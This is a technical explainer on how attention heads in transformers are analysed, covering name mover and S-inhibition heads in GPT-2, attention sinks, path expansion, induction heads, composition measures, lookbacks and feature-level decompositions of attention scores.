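Heads A and B both rank the right name first, but B attends to it only slightly more than to anything else. Heads A and C have the same margin between the names, but C puts 94% of its attention on the first token, leaving little for either name. C ranks the right name first among the names but second among all sources, so a rank-1 rate is ambiguous unless the report states which sources it covers. Random ranking would put the right name first 50% of the time among two names and about 8% of the time among 13 sources.

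In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) measure which name a name mover attends to more with an "inhibition score", which is the head's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. They define it as a difference of attention scores, but a value of 1 means full attention to the indirect object, so it is a difference of attention weights. It would be 0.76 for head A and 0.04 for head C. The difference in weights better reflects the head's contribution to the output, because it multiplies the OV margin when the head copies both names equally well. The score margin is better for identifying a preference, because attention to other tokens doesn't affect it.

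Like the logit margin, the score margin has to be computed both when Mary is the correct name and when John is. If the correct name's score is 3 higher than the other's when Mary is correct, but 1 lower when John is correct, the scores have a fixed bias of 2 toward Mary, or toward Mary's position, and a component of only 1 that depends on which name is correct.

### Choosing the alternatives

A margin over a randomly chosen word is easy to achieve and says little about why the head prefers the right source. Better alternatives each test a particular explanation:

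| Alternative source | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same token at another position | The head attends to this token wherever it occurs |
| Another token at the same position | The head attends to this position whatever word is there |
| The most recent tokens | The head attends to whatever is nearby |
| The first token of the text | The head isn't selecting anything and is attending to a default position |

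Two occurrences of "John" have the same token embedding. If a head scores one of them higher, the difference must come from their positions or from what earlier layers added to their vectors. If the head gives both the same score, the claim that it finds a particular mention is wrong.

To test another token at the same position, a researcher can exchange Mary and John in the prompt. This changes the keys, but it can also change the query, because earlier heads carry information about the names to the end of the sentence. If the query changes, the two scores aren't comparable. Keeping the query from the original prompt and replacing only the key avoids this problem. A researcher can also compare the margins from the two complete prompts, since each margin comes from a single query, but this tests the query and the keys together.

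In the indirect object task, a preference for recent words would favour John over Mary, because John's second mention is the name closest to the end. A head that always attended to the later name in the first clause would pick the right name only about half the time, because the names appear in both orders. None of Wang and colleagues' templates starts with a name, so it is easy to tell attention to a name from attention to the first token.

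### Resting attention on the first token

Attention weights always sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when no token matches their query. The induction heads they studied, for example, attend to the first token when the current token hasn't occurred before.

In GPT-2 small, the first token receives more than half of all attention in most layers. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran the model on 300 samples of ordinary language, mathematics problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens. Tokens in the second half of a sample gave the first token an average of 0.563 of their attention across all the heads in eight of the 12 layers, including the layers with the name movers.

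The main cause they found is the query bias term, b_Q^T W_K x_j, which a bare QK table leaves out. This term is much larger for the first position than for any other, so it draws attention there from everywhere in the text. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced its size to the first MLP, which turns the first position's vector into one with three extremely large coordinates. The key weights for these coordinates line up with the query bias in almost every layer. They tested each part of this account by changing it and measuring attention to the first token again:

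| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero, keeping its position vector | 0.561 |
| Set the key weights for the three large coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |

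The effect depends on the word's position and hardly at all on which word it is. The query bias accounts for slightly more than half of the effect, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other factors contribute. They also note that many models without query biases still attend heavily to the first token, so the mechanism must differ between architectures.

A researcher who ranks the sources by x_i^T W_QK x_j alone could rank the right name first even though the head puts most of its attention on the first token when the model runs. The difference in score between two names later in the text is less affected by this error, because neither gets the extra score that the first position gets. The query bias term may still affect that difference, though, and including it takes only one extra dot product per source.

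A large weight on the first token also doesn't mean the head moves much information from there. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source, ‖v_j‖. This value-weighted attention is more informative because the value vectors at resting positions are small. If a head puts 0.56 of its attention on a first token with a value vector of length 0.5, and 0.3 on the token "Mary" with a vector of length 10, the products are 0.28 and 3. "Mary" contributes about 91% of their sum, although its attention weight is lower.

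The length of v_j changes if we rescale W_V and undo the rescaling in W_O, even though the head's behaviour stays the same. The length of W_OV x_j, the vector that the head writes, does not change. Neither length shows which logits the head raises. To measure how much each source contributes to Mary's lead over John, we multiply its attention weight by its logit margin. A first token with a logit margin near zero adds almost nothing, however much attention it gets.

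Dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to one would preserve the ratios between the names, but it would make head C look just like head A.

### Why the query has to make the choice

Consider two prompts that differ in one word:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary"
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John"

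GPT-2 computes the vector at each position using only that position and earlier ones. The two prompts are identical up to the comma, so the vectors at the first "Mary" and the first "John" are the same in both prompts at every layer, and so are the keys that a name mover computes from them. Yet the head should attend to Mary in one prompt and to John in the other. Because the difference k_Mary − k_John is fixed, the score margin can change sign only if the query changes.

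Wang and colleagues made a weaker version of this argument. They investigated the name movers' queries because the indirect object appears early in the sentence, so its key probably doesn't contain much information about the task. The keys of the two names in the first clause can't contain any information about which name will be repeated.

The query comes from the last token, which is "to" in both prompts. A name mover's QK table has only one row for "to", with one score for Mary and one for John. If Mary's score is 0.5 higher, the table gives the right name for the first prompt and the wrong one for the second. Over any collection of such pairs, choosing the higher-scoring name is right exactly half the time, unless there are ties. Effective embeddings don't help, because they also assign one vector to each token.

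The table can still help answer other questions, such as whether names score higher than words like "store" when the destination is "to". Which name the head attends to depends on what other heads have added to the vector at the end of the sentence.

### S-inhibition heads

The name movers' attention to the indirect object averages 0.59, which leaves 0.41 for the subject's two mentions and all the other tokens. On average, the right name therefore gets clearly more attention than the wrong one. But the average can hide failures, because a head would also average 0.59 if it put nearly all its attention on the right name in 60% of the prompts and none in the rest.

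To find where this preference comes from, Wang and colleagues applied path patching again, this time to what each earlier head contributes to the name movers' queries. Patching four of these heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) clearly reduced the right name's lead. When all four were patched together, the name movers attended less to the indirect object and more to the first mention of the subject. Wang and colleagues called the four S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject, S.

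From the end of the sentence, these four heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the subject's second mention. Their output could identify the repeated name, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs, or it could identify a position, so that the name movers avoid the second of the two names, whoever that is. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. Both have the same effect in the original prompt, so observing the model on ordinary examples can't separate them.

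The researchers separated them by running the model on altered prompts and copying the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads into the run on the original prompt. They altered the prompts in three ways, alone and in combination: replacing the names with random ones, swapping the names in the first clause, and making the other person the subject of the second clause. With the original prompt, this gives six cases. The table below shows an example of each for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the last column shows how far "Mary" is ahead of "John" after the patch, averaged over the dataset.

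| Prompt that supplies the S-inhibition outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Tom …, Tom gave | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | inverted | original | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | original | inverted | −0.99 |
| When Tom and Anna …, Tom gave | unrelated | inverted | −1.96 |
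| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

The position signal matters more than the token signal. Inverting only the token signal reduces the correct name's lead from 3.55 to 1.77, but the model still prefers "Mary". Inverting only the position signal makes the model prefer "John", even though the token signal still marks John as the name to avoid. When both signals are inverted, the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally prefers the correct one. The name movers' attention changes with these preferences, and when both signals are inverted, they attend to the subject's first mention and copy it.

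Wang and colleagues summarise the six results with the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

where each signal is 1 when it is original and −1 when it is inverted, and S_tok is 0 for unrelated names. They report an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same equation in its high-level model of the task.

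In all six cases, the actual logit difference is higher than this formula predicts, by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding a constant of about 0.28 would cut the average error to roughly a third. This suggests that something other than the S-inhibition heads slightly increases the logit difference in favor of the right name, although six averages aren't enough to identify it.

These numbers are logit differences, so they combine the effects of the name movers' attention, their copying and any response from later heads. For attention alone, Wang and colleagues report that the two signals account for all of the average difference between the name movers' attention to the indirect object and their attention to the subject's first mention.

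### What the position signal encodes

A position signal could encode a name's absolute position or the distance between the subject's two mentions. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts with longer openings, which moved all the names further from the start without changing that distance. The logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after), which rules out a signal based on absolute position. They expected the signal to mostly encode the distance between the two mentions.

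Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, decomposed the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers into many directions, most of which had a recognisable meaning. They concluded that the position signal instead encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". The experiment with longer openings can't distinguish between the two accounts, because it changes neither the distance between the mentions nor the order of the names around "and".

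A signal with only two values, such as "before" and "after", could fit into a single direction of the residual stream. The score margin gives a way to find that direction. For one name mover, and ignoring the small variations in layer normalisation, the margin is linear in the vector at the end of the sentence. The direction that changes it fastest is therefore

W_QK (x_IO − x_S1)

where x_IO and x_S1 are the vectors at the two names in the first clause. For *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), researchers computed this kind of direction for the name movers' attention scores. They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names in the first clause, and copied the part of the final position's vector that lay along this one direction, just after layer 8. Since the same name is repeated in both prompts, this inverts the position signal and leaves the token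 signal alone.

The right name's lead fell by an average of 111.5%, and the model predicted the wrong name in 45.1% of cases. Copying the entire 768-dimensional vector had only a moderately larger effect: the lead fell by 123.6%, and the model predicted the wrong name in 54.8% of cases. These results agree fairly well with the six-case experiment, where inverting the position signal alone moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, a fall of 128%. Copying only the part of the direction that the name movers' query matrices can't read reduced the lead by just 2.2%, so nearly all of the effect depends on the part they can read.

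Merullo and colleagues controlled the same signal without taking it from another prompt. They decomposed the OV matrix of each S-inhibition head into singular directions and found one in head 8.10 that strongly affects name mover 9.9. On 200 prompts, they replaced head 8.10's output with this direction, scaled by different amounts. Scaling it one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was the subject. The replacement contained no information from the sentence, so the direction can only indicate one of the two name positions.

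A signal with two values can't select among ten items, so Merullo and colleagues tested how the mechanism works with more alternatives. They gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, followed by the same list reordered with one object missing, and prompted it to name the missing object. With more than two objects, scaling a single direction moved the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Scaling three directions together could also select objects in between, but the regions of scaling values that selected each object began to fragment at around nine or ten objects.

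When the researchers set these three directions according to the position of the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. These gains show that the name mover can follow a more accurate query than the model normally gives it, up to a limit. Because the intervention supplied the answer's position, they aren't evidence that the model could have worked it out.

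If the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from a name because it is repeated, repeating both names should make the name movers attend less selectively to the right one. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces both names and the part in which John gives something away. The right name's average lead fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, as a control, the lead rose slightly above normal, to 3.64, so the longer prompt didn't cause the drop.

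In the confusing prompts, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second mention of each name. This fits the prediction, but Wang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand what happens in these prompts and that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the subject's second mention, but the position signal they write depends on where the first mention was. The token at the second mention is "John" whether the sentence began with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", so heads in earlier layers must already have written information about the first mention into the vector there.

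## Attention that depends on earlier heads

A QK table has only one row and one column for "John", so it can't show what earlier heads have added to the vector at the subject's second mention. Every head after the first layer computes its queries and keys partly from such additions.

### Expanding the score into terms

The residual stream is a sum, so we can split an attention score according to where its ingredients came from. Take a model with two layers of attention and no MLPs, ignore layer normalisation, and consider a single head h in the first layer. At position i, it writes

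w_i = Σ_k A^h_ik W_OV^h e_k

where e_k is the embedding of the token at position k. A second-layer head reads e_i + w_i at the destination and e_j + w_j at the source, and its score is

(e_i + w_i)^T W_QK (e_j + w_j) = e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK w_j + w_i^T W_QK e_j + w_i^T W_QK w_j

| Term | Query information comes from | Key information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| e_i^T W_QK e_j | the destination token | the source token |
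| e_i^T W_QK w_j | the destination token | tokens that h read from the source position |
| w_i^T W_QK e_j | tokens that h read from the destination | the source token |
| w_i^T W_QK w_j | tokens that h read from the destination | tokens that h read from the source position |

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The QK table covers only the first term, but each other term has its own table. The second term's table is W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E. Its rows are still destination tokens, but its columns are the tokens that head h attended to, and h's attention weights determine how much each column contributes.

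With 12 heads in the first layer, each side of the product has 13 parts, so the score has 169 terms. For a name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the input is the sum of 108 head outputs, nine MLP outputs, a token embedding and a position embedding, which gives more than 14,000 terms. Most are probably negligible, but the weights of one head aren't enough to tell which.

Layer normalisation complicates the expansion because it divides the whole sum by a number that depends on every part. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) splits scores this way in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The paper first converts its models to run without layer normalisation so that the parts add up to the score.

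### Query, key and value composition

A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In query composition (Q-composition), the output contributes to the later head's queries, as when S-inhibition heads affect the queries of name mover heads. In key composition (K-composition), it contributes to the keys. Q-composition and K-composition both change where the later head attends. In value composition (V-composition), the output contributes to the values, which changes what the later head moves.

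A pair of heads linked by V-composition works like an additional head. If head 2 moves information that head 1 wrote, the combined OV matrix is W_OV² W_OV¹, and the combined attention from position i to position k is Σ_j A²_ij A¹_jk. Together, two heads that each attend to the previous token carry information forward two positions. Elhage and colleagues call such pairs virtual attention heads. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already serve this purpose. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, each a possible virtual head.

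To check whether virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model, the researchers ran it several times with the attention weights fixed at their normal values. In the first run, they recorded every head's output but added none to the residual stream, so only the direct route from embedding to logits remained. In the second, they added the recorded outputs, which allowed routes through one head. A third run allowed routes through two heads, and its loss was only slightly lower than the second's. The experiment didn't measure the effects of Q- or K-composition, which were already built into the fixed attention weights.

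### How an induction head works

K-composition is what makes induction heads possible. They complete patterns of the form [A][B] … [A] with [B]. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, so that A is "Harry" and B is "Potter". In the simplest version:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "Potter" to "Harry" and writes a form of "Harry" into the vector at "Potter". It does the same at every position, so each vector carries a record of the token before it.
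2. The induction head computes a key at "Potter". Its key weights read the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key encodes "Harry".
3. At the second "Harry", the induction head computes a query that encodes the current token, which is also "Harry".
4. The query and the key match, which gives "Potter" a high attention score.
5. The OV path copies the token at the attended position and raises the logit of "Potter".

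The match comes from the second term of the expansion, e_i^T W_QK w_j. The token "Potter" determines what the head writes but has almost no effect on how much attention its position receives, because the key depends on what came before it.

The QK table alone can be badly misleading about where an induction head attends. Suppose the text is a start marker followed by "Harry Potter met Harry", and the head's QK table is zero everywhere. Suppose also that the K-composition term is 4 (after division by √d_head) when the destination token equals the token before the source, and 0 otherwise. From the last "Harry", the scores of the five positions are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, so "Potter" gets 93% of the attention, whereas the QK table alone would give each position 20%. If the OV path adds 2 to the logit of a fully attended token, the head adds about 1.9 to "Potter" and less than 0.1 to any other token.

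Gradient-based attribution methods can fail here too. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to the key hardly changes the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a method would then assign little importance to the first "Harry", although the whole mechanism depends on it.

A one-layer model can't form induction heads, because its keys contain only the token at their own position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) tested whether this limit on the keys is the obstacle. They built a one-layer model in which each key is a learned mixture of the current and previous positions' keys, so no earlier head has to supply information about the previous token. Models with at least two layers normally go through an abrupt change early in training, when induction heads form and predictions late in a text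 improve sharply. The modified one-layer model also went through this change, but an ordinary one-layer model didn't. A two-layer model with the same modification went through it earlier than usual.

GPT-2 seems to have a second mechanism, which relies on Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out the two side by side:

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
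|---|---|---|
| Earlier head attends to | the previous token | an earlier copy of the current token |
| It writes | that token's identity | that copy's position |
| The induction head's query contains | the current token | the position of the earlier copy |
| It matches a key that contains | the preceding token | the next position along |

The second mechanism needs position vectors in the residual stream. GPT-2 has them, but rotary models and the small models that Elhage and Olsson's group trained do not. So in GPT-2 a head can behave exactly like an induction head without a matching term through a previous-token head. GPT-2 also has the first mechanism. Merullo and colleagues study K-composition from head 4.11, a previous-token head, to head 5.5, an induction head.

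Real induction heads can also match on more than one token. In some two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. They suggest that this head lets an induction head compare earlier context on the query side with earlier context on the key side. This comparison would correspond to the fourth term of the expansion.

### Two predictions for the weights

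Under the K-composition account, the table that runs through the previous-token head, W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E, should be a matching table, in which each token scores highest with itself. The induction head's ordinary OV table should copy. The previous-token head's own OV table doesn't need to look like copying, because the head can write "Harry" in any form that the induction head's key weights can read.

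Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions in a two-layer model using eigenvalue positivity, which is close to 1 when a table mostly maps combinations of tokens to themselves. They plotted each head by the positivity of its QK term and of its OV table. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are high.

The researchers first noticed these heads because they had unusually strong K-composition, and part of the test then examined the K-composition term. They argue that this does not make the test circular, because strong K-composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, and nothing in the selection favoured positive OV eigenvalues either. The arithmetic supports this. They measured composition by the size of a matrix product, and reversing the sign of W_OV^prev would leave that size unchanged while turning every positive eigenvalue negative. Selecting heads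 by size alone could therefore have produced eigenvalues of either sign.

They also ran the model on uniformly random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary language statistics don't help predict such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The weight and behaviour tests therefore agree, although the published plot covers only one small model without MLPs.

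### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

Reading weights gets much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They computed a score for each property and averaged each over 10 sequences.

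**Prefix matching.** They generated 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated them four times and put a start marker in front. The score is the head's average attention to the tokens that induction would predict next. (The paper's appendix describes the targets as the tokens that preceded the earlier copies, but this conflicts with its main definition.)

The copying test used 25 random tokens. It computed the logits the head adds through the unembedding, subtracted their mean and set negative values to zero. It then divided the increase for the attended token by the total increase for all tokens in the sequence, and rescaled the ratio to run from −1 (the head raises only other tokens' logits) to 1 (it raises only the attended token's logit).

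Unlike the top-5 copy score used for name movers, this copying score compares each token with its rivals. A head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score close to −1. The researchers acknowledge that they forgot the start marker in the copying test, so some heads that match prefixes on real text got unusually low scores.

Prefix matching can be compared with a head's weights without choosing one previous-token head by hand. Every earlier head h is scored by how much attention it pays to the previous token on a sample text. The matrices W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E are then summed over the earlier heads, each multiplied by its head's score. The trace of the sum should be large and positive for an induction head.

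In the small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues report that this trace correlates well with prefix matching and that OV eigenvalue positivity correlates well with copying. They show both relationships in scatter plots but give no coefficients in the text. These models are also favourable for the test because the Q-composition mechanism isn't available in them. In GPT-2, an induction head that used that mechanism could have a high prefix-matching score but a low trace.

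Heads that score high on one behavioural measure, prefix matching or copying, usually score high on the other. But in models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well and had negative copying scores, so they attend to the token that induction would predict and lower its logit.

Attention is also an imperfect guide to a head's causal effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words or entities. The second kind tends to attend to an entity's last token. For both kinds, the correlations between attention scores and intervention-based scores appeared significant, but the plots were noisy.

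### Measuring composition from the weights

Elhage and colleagues introduced composition scores to find out which pairs of heads interact. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the scores are

Q-composition: ‖(W_QK²)^T W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

K-composition: ‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

V-composition: ‖W_OV² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_OV²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Each numerator is large when head 2 reads the directions that head 1 writes to. The transpose in the first formula appears because the query enters W_QK from the left. The researchers subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape, which would be about 1/√768, or 0.036, in GPT-2 small.

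A high K-composition score means that a later head could use what an earlier head writes. Whether it does depends on where the earlier head attends and what information is at those positions. The score is also unsigned, so it can't distinguish a head that attends more to matching tokens from one that attends less to them.

In the original 2021 diagram, the two-layer model had significant K-composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, and no significant Q- or V-composition. The software error that reversed the order of the factors affected this diagram. The software computed the norm of a product such as W_K² W_OV¹ (W_Q²)^T instead of the norm of W_QK² W_OV¹. That product is large when the later head's key reads the subspace that the earlier head writes to and the later head's query uses the same subspace. An induction head needs this arrangement, so the faulty measure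 made induction stand out and filtered out most other interactions.

In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The simplest account of induction is therefore still correct, but the model contains more composition of other kinds than was claimed. The reply to the circularity objection still holds, because the faulty norm also ignores signs.

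*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during training. In later stages, the scores fell between induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads, which suggests that the connection became more selective.

Rankings of composition in GPT-2 small need a control. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked the earlier heads that feed each later head on 100 examples from the indirect object task. With layer 0 excluded, an S-inhibition head appeared in every case for the name movers (median rank 4). For the induction heads, a previous-token head appeared in 98% of cases (median rank 4), and a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, appeared in every case (median rank 2). The duplicate-token result is what GPT-2's Q-composition mechanism would produce, but the ranking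 combines all three kinds of composition, so it can't confirm that mechanism. With layer 0 included, two duplicate-token heads ranked first and second almost everywhere, but they ranked just as highly on control sentences, so their rank isn't evidence of a role specific to the task.

### The projection kernel

The composition score gives more weight to directions with large singular values. If one head writes to exactly the 64 dimensions that another head reads, all with equal strength, their composition score is 1/√64, or 0.125. Two heads that share only one direction can score almost 1 if that direction dominates both matrices.

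In January 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* proposed an alternative that ignores size altogether. For K-composition, it compares the subspace that the earlier head's W_O writes to with the subspace that the later head's W_K reads from. If U and U′ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

PK = ‖U^T U′‖² = Σ_m cos² θ_m

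where the θ_m are the principal angles between the subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. In GPT-2 small, PK runs from 0 to 64 and roughly counts shared dimensions. Two random subspaces have an average PK of 64²/768, or about 5.3.

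Ignoring size could be a drawback, because a direction the head barely uses counts as much as its main one. In a two-layer model, PK was still high for the two pairs that link the previous-token heads to the top induction head and low for all others. The composition score picked out only one of these pairs and was relatively high for many others.

Across all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures rank pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19, so the measures differ most on the pairs that researchers would choose to study. The highest PK values include links that other evidence supports, such as those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6, and from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to the keys of induction heads.

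The researchers then tested whether each measure's top pairs contain heads with known roles in the indirect object task. They treated 36 of the 144 heads as correct and summarised precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. A random ranking would score around 0.25.

| Measure | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
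| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

The last two are general measures of similarity between matrices, and both outperformed the projection kernel on V-composition. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 over the three columns, compared with 0.265 for the composition score. The projection kernel also had the higher average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

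This result is useful, but the test is narrow. A measure scores well for rediscovering heads from one task and loses points for finding real interactions that serve other purposes, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The kernel also misses known links. For example, the S-inhibition heads' keys should depend on duplicate-token and induction heads, but those PK values are too small to appear among the top 30. Unexpectedly, the diagram of strong links connected head 4.7 to many others. This head attends mostly to its own position. It may pass information on to later heads, but the residual stream already does that, so what the head adds is unclear.

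### Lookbacks

In the simplest induction head, an earlier head prepares only the key. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in which earlier heads prepare both the key and the query by copying the same reference information to two token positions. The copy at the earlier position, called the address, sits in the residual stream beside the payload, which is the information to be retrieved. The copy at the later position, called the pointer, forms the query. The address forms the key, and when the two match, the OV path copies the payload to the later position.

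They studied this using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, such as beer or coffee. The model then has to state what one character believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and each experiment used 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

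They hypothesize that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. At each drink, the labels of its character and container serve as the address, and the drink's own label is the payload. One lookback uses the question to retrieve the right drink's label, and a second uses that label as a pointer to retrieve the drink itself.

The test of the second lookback works because copying a pointer and copying the payload should produce different answers. For example, the original story might mention beer first and coffee second, with coffee as the right answer. The second story mentions the characters and containers in the opposite order, with new drinks, and its right answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the run on the original. If that vector contains the answer, the model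 should output "tea". If it contains only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories.

Patching layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", while patching layers after 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. The retrieval therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56. If the final token simply accumulated evidence for the right drink, we wouldn't expect patching to produce "beer" at any layer.

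To find the addresses, they reversed the order of the two sentences in the story and replaced the vector at each drink in the original with the vector at the same drink in the reversed story, so that the word stayed the same and only its place in the order changed. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 made the model answer with the other drink.

A third experiment added sentences stating whether one character could see the other's actions. The researchers patched in vectors from a story in which the character could see, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both places were patched together. A match between two copies would produce this pattern, since changing only one leaves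 them inconsistent. With just two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what the payload was.

Prakash and colleagues consider lookbacks fundamentally different from induction heads, in which the information moves only to the token after the earlier occurrence. In the expanded score, the simplest induction head relies on the term where only the key contains information from earlier heads, while a lookback relies on the term where both the query and the key contain it. The distinction is less sharp for complex induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues describe as also moving information into the query.

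The lookback experiments patch whole residual stream vectors, or selected subspaces of them, at particular tokens and layers. They give good evidence about when the pointer, address and payload are present and what happens when they disagree, but they don't identify which heads match the pointer to the address, or test whether those heads' W_QK matrices score the right address above the wrong one.

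## Splitting an attention score into features

Patching a whole vector can show that it holds a pointer or an address, but not which part of the vector raised an attention score. A QK table over tokens can't show this either. Expanding the score by earlier heads shows which head wrote each contribution, but not what the contribution means.

An alternative is to describe each vector by the features it contains. A feature is a direction in the residual stream with a recognisable meaning, such as "this token is a first name". Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list (the dictionary). The weight on a feature is called its activation.

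### Pairs of features

Suppose an SAE gives the destination and source vectors as

x_i = Σ_k a_k f_k + b + ε_i and x_j = Σ_l c_l f_l + b + ε_j

where the f are feature directions, a_k and c_l are activations, b is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. The attention score is then

x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k Σ_l a_k c_l (f_k^T W_QK f_l) + terms that contain b or ε

The number in brackets depends only on the weights and the dictionary, and it measures how strongly feature k in the query interacts with feature l in the key. The numbers for all pairs form a QK table over features, and the OV path has a similar table. A forum post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, applies this idea to layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features. Only active features contribute to a particular score, so with 50 active features at each position, the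 score has 2,500 feature-pair terms and 204 terms that contain b or ε.

Consider an invented name mover with two features on each side. The table shows how strongly they interact, after division by √d_head, with the query activations in brackets:

| Query feature | Key feature "is a name" | Key feature "is listed first" |
|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" (2) | 1.5 | 0 |
| "The first name is the answer" (1.5) | 0.2 | 1 |

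Both key features have activation 1 at Mary. At John, only "is a name" is active, and at "store" neither is. Mary's score is 2 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 1 = 4.8, John's is 3.3, and the score for "store" is 0. The attention weights are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

The largest term in Mary's score is 3, from "a name comes next" and "is a name". It explains why the head attends to names but contributes nothing to Mary's margin over John, because John's score contains the same term. The whole margin of 1.5 comes from a term that makes up less than a third of Mary's score. In general, the score margin is

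s = Σ_k Σ_l a_k (c_l^right − c_l^alternative) (f_k^T W_QK f_l) / √d_head + error terms

Features that are equally active at both sources cancel in the difference between the two attention scores. The constant b on the source side also cancels, though exactly only if layer normalisation scales both sources equally. A method therefore has to compare the terms at both sources to explain why a head attends to one and not the other. Even a correct list of the largest terms at one source can fail to explain this, because those terms may be equally large at the other.

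### Feature interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that earlier work on circuits of features treated attention as a constant. Such a circuit might show that a model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there. One forerunner, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), includes an example of how single SAE features contribute to an attention score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied the expansion to several prompts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

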